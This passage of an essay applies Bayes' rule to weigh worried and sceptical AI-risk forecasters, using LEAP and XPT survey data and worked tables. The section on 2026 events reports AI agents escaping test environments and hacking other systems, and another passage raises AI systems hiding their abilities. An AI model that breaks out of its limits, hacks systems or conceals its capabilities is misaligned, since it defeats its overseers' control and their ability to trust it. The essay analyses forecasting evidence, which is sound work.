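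Both groups had also raised their forecasts of how much AI will matter. The panel uses a scale on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' larger increase cut the gap by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17.

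This convergence is reasonable after the surprises of 2025, but it means that future events will provide less evidence about which group is right. If the harmful event in the table happens by 2050, an outsider who began with equal weights should give the experts 47% and the superforecasters 53%. Even a deadly AI accident would barely distinguish between the groups, and it would slightly favour the superforecasters, who have a reputation for scepticism.

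The mathematics questions show the same difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI agents had found. Most forecasters had thought this unlikely so soon, but experts, superforecasters and the public had all given similar probabilities, so the likelihood ratio between the groups is close to 1.

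The ratio is larger between individuals. A quarter of the experts had put the chance of such a solution by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less, a ratio of at least 5. But a low forecast didn't always mean low expectations of AI. Some forecasters pointed out that the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication, which made early dates almost impossible whatever AI could do.

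Experts and superforecasters are also only rough stand-ins for the two camps. The institute plans to look for "schools of thought" in LEAP by grouping people with similar patterns of answers. If it also compares the groups' AI risk estimates, analysts could calculate likelihood ratios between actual camps.

The questions also have to ask for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first prominently reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Panelists had actually predicted what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030, and the institute corrected the wording after readers noticed. Someone who is 51% sure that the share will be 23% gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from that answer.

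### Fast progress and dangerous AI are separate questions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how quickly AI improves. A camp could be wrong about that but right about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Evidence about speed should change an outsider's view of the danger only to the extent that the two are correlated.

Suppose an outsider gives 50% weight to AI being dangerous and 50% to fast progress. The outsider then sees evidence that is four times as likely if progress is fast but is otherwise unrelated to danger.

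| Connection between speed and danger | Fast and dangerous | Fast and safe | Slow and dangerous | Slow and safe | Weight of "dangerous" after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Strong | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 68% |
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The earlier example of a mixture that moved from 25% to 40% used only two models, so it corresponds to the first row. Real opinions are more varied. In the 2026 LEAP survey, superforecasters expected AI to improve at least as fast as the experts expected, yet 69.8% of them thought it would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts. These answers give little reason to assume that people who expect fast progress also expect danger, although a person can expect mostly good effects and still fear a catastrophe.

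Faster progress can also raise the risk directly. The LEAP experts' median risk of catastrophe was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and optimists and pessimists both argued that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But a fivefold increase is small compared with the gap in the adversarial collaboration, where the final medians were 0.12% and 20%. A typical sceptic who learned that progress will be rapid and multiplied their estimate by five would reach 0.6%.

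People who worry about AI have a fairly good record of predicting how fast it will improve. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Their median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were less accurate outside the benchmarks. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

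This record can't shift the weights by itself, because a likelihood ratio also requires the probabilities that sceptics would have given, and no comparable group of sceptics took part. The survey did compare people who expected such machines by 2030 with people who expected them later, but found no significant difference in their scores on the benchmark questions. Epoch AI explains that a person with a long timeline may expect benchmark results to improve quickly but doubt that high results bring such machines much closer.

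Some results are more closely related to danger. During 2025, OpenAI raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which the forecasters in the survey had given a 30% chance of happening. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, experts and superforecasters predicted that certain AI capabilities relevant to biological weapons would not appear until at least 2030, but later research indicated that AI already had some of them. Both groups were wrong in the same direction, so the result hardly favours either.

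A result that surprises both camps should make an outsider suspect that both models are missing something. Suppose the outsider had put 20% on futures that neither camp imagined and thought the result had a 25% chance in those futures, while both camps gave it 5%. The probability of those futures then rises from 20% to 56%, leaving 22% for each camp.

AI help with biological weapons is also mainly evidence about misuse. It has little bearing on whether AI systems will pursue their own goals, which was one of the main disputes in the adversarial collaboration. Evidence on that question has to come from how AI systems behave.

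### Two ways to read the events of 2026

By December 2026, according to Reuters, both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. A worried forecaster could see the incidents as an early form of the loss of control they had predicted, since the agents broke limits their makers had set. A sceptic could see them as the kind of security failures that any new software has, which companies find, disclose and fix long before anything worse happens.

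Each reading implies a different likelihood ratio, partly because each describes a different event. The probabilities below are invented but consistent with one another, since each event includes the one above it.

| Description of the event | Sceptical camp | Worried camp | Worried camp's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent somewhere gets out of a test environment | 90% | 95% | 51% |
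| Agents from two leading companies do so and hack other systems | 30% | 60% | 67% |
| The same, and the companies discover and disclose it themselves | 25% | 20% | 44% |

The same incidents raise or lower the weights depending on how much detail the description includes. Bayes' rule requires all the relevant facts, so in principle the fullest description is the right one. In practice, each camp will stress the details that suit it, such as the hacking or the disclosure. People also have to estimate the probabilities after the incidents, when a sceptic can easily believe they had expected such incidents.

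An outsider can't consistently count every possible outcome as evidence for the same camp. Suppose the outsider starts with a weight of 50% on each camp and gives escapes a 60% chance of happening during the year. If a sceptic argues that escapes should lower the worried camp's weight to 45%, because the companies dealt with them, then a year without escapes should have raised that weight to 57.5%. Otherwise the expected weight after the year would differ from 50%, and the outsider should have changed it already. A sceptic who would also have lowered the weight after a quiet year is therefore making a mistake. So is a worried person who would raise it after escapes, as a sign of danger, and also after a quiet year, as a sign that AI systems are hiding their abilities.

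Anthropic's decision to temporarily withhold its Mythos model divided forecasters in a similar way. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists when a major government would restrict an AI release. Those who expected a restriction soon thought the decision showed that AI had become dangerously capable. Those who expected one later argued that companies' voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

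That decision supports the first group's expectation, though it didn't settle the survey question, because the models were already on the market. Its meaning for AI risk is less clear. It may be evidence that the worried camp is right about what AI can do, but it may also make catastrophe less likely, since it shows that a government is willing to step in. Suppose the worried camp's weight rises from 50% to 60%, but the risk under its model falls from 50% to 40%, while the sceptics' estimate stays at 0.1%. The pooled estimate then moves only from 25.05% to 24.04%, which hides both changes.

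### If the weights never move

One objection is that a mixture is uninformative if no event can change its weights. The camps would then agree about everything people can observe before a catastrophe and differ only about the catastrophe. An analyst who reports 25% would only be reporting that they started with equal weights.

The camps do disagree about some things that people can check, so the premise is too strong. One XPT question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Someone who starts with equal weight on each group would move to 90% on the experts and 10% on the superforecasters if he does, and to 48% and 52% if he doesn't. As with the red and green flags, the outcome both groups expect would change the weights very little. Even the unexpected outcome would be evidence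 about how fast AI is advancing more than about how dangerous it is.

Waiting to see whether humanity survives is hardly a better test. Suppose the worried camp gives extinction by 2100 a 50% chance and the sceptics give it 0.1%. If humanity is alive in 2100 and there is no other new evidence, an outsider who started by giving the two camps equal weight should now give the worried camp a third of the weight. Extinction would raise that weight to 99.8%, but no one would be alive to use the evidence.

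A disagreement can be real even if nobody can test it in advance. Two engineers might agree that a new bridge will carry any lorry up to 20 tonnes but disagree about whether it will collapse under 40. Each safe crossing by a lorry under 20 tonnes fits both predictions equally well, so it gives no reason to favour either engineer. One of them is still wrong, and which one matters to anyone driving a 40-tonne lorry across. The disagreement about AI has the same form if the danger appears only in systems far more capable than any that exist.

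Untestability is also no reason to prefer averaging log-odds, since nobody can observe the probability that the noise model says everyone is estimating.

The objection is still a good reason not to treat the mixture as precise. If evidence barely constrains the weights, the mixture could fall anywhere in a wide range, so an analyst shouldn't publish 25% as a finding.

The weights on the two camps may stay the same because both predicted the same events, or because each explains every event afterwards. Only forecasts written down beforehand, like the advance agreements recommended in the essay on non-canonical probabilities, can distinguish these cases. Most of the questions from the 2023 collaboration will have answers in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much being right about AI in 2030 should increase trust in a camp's forecasts for 2100.
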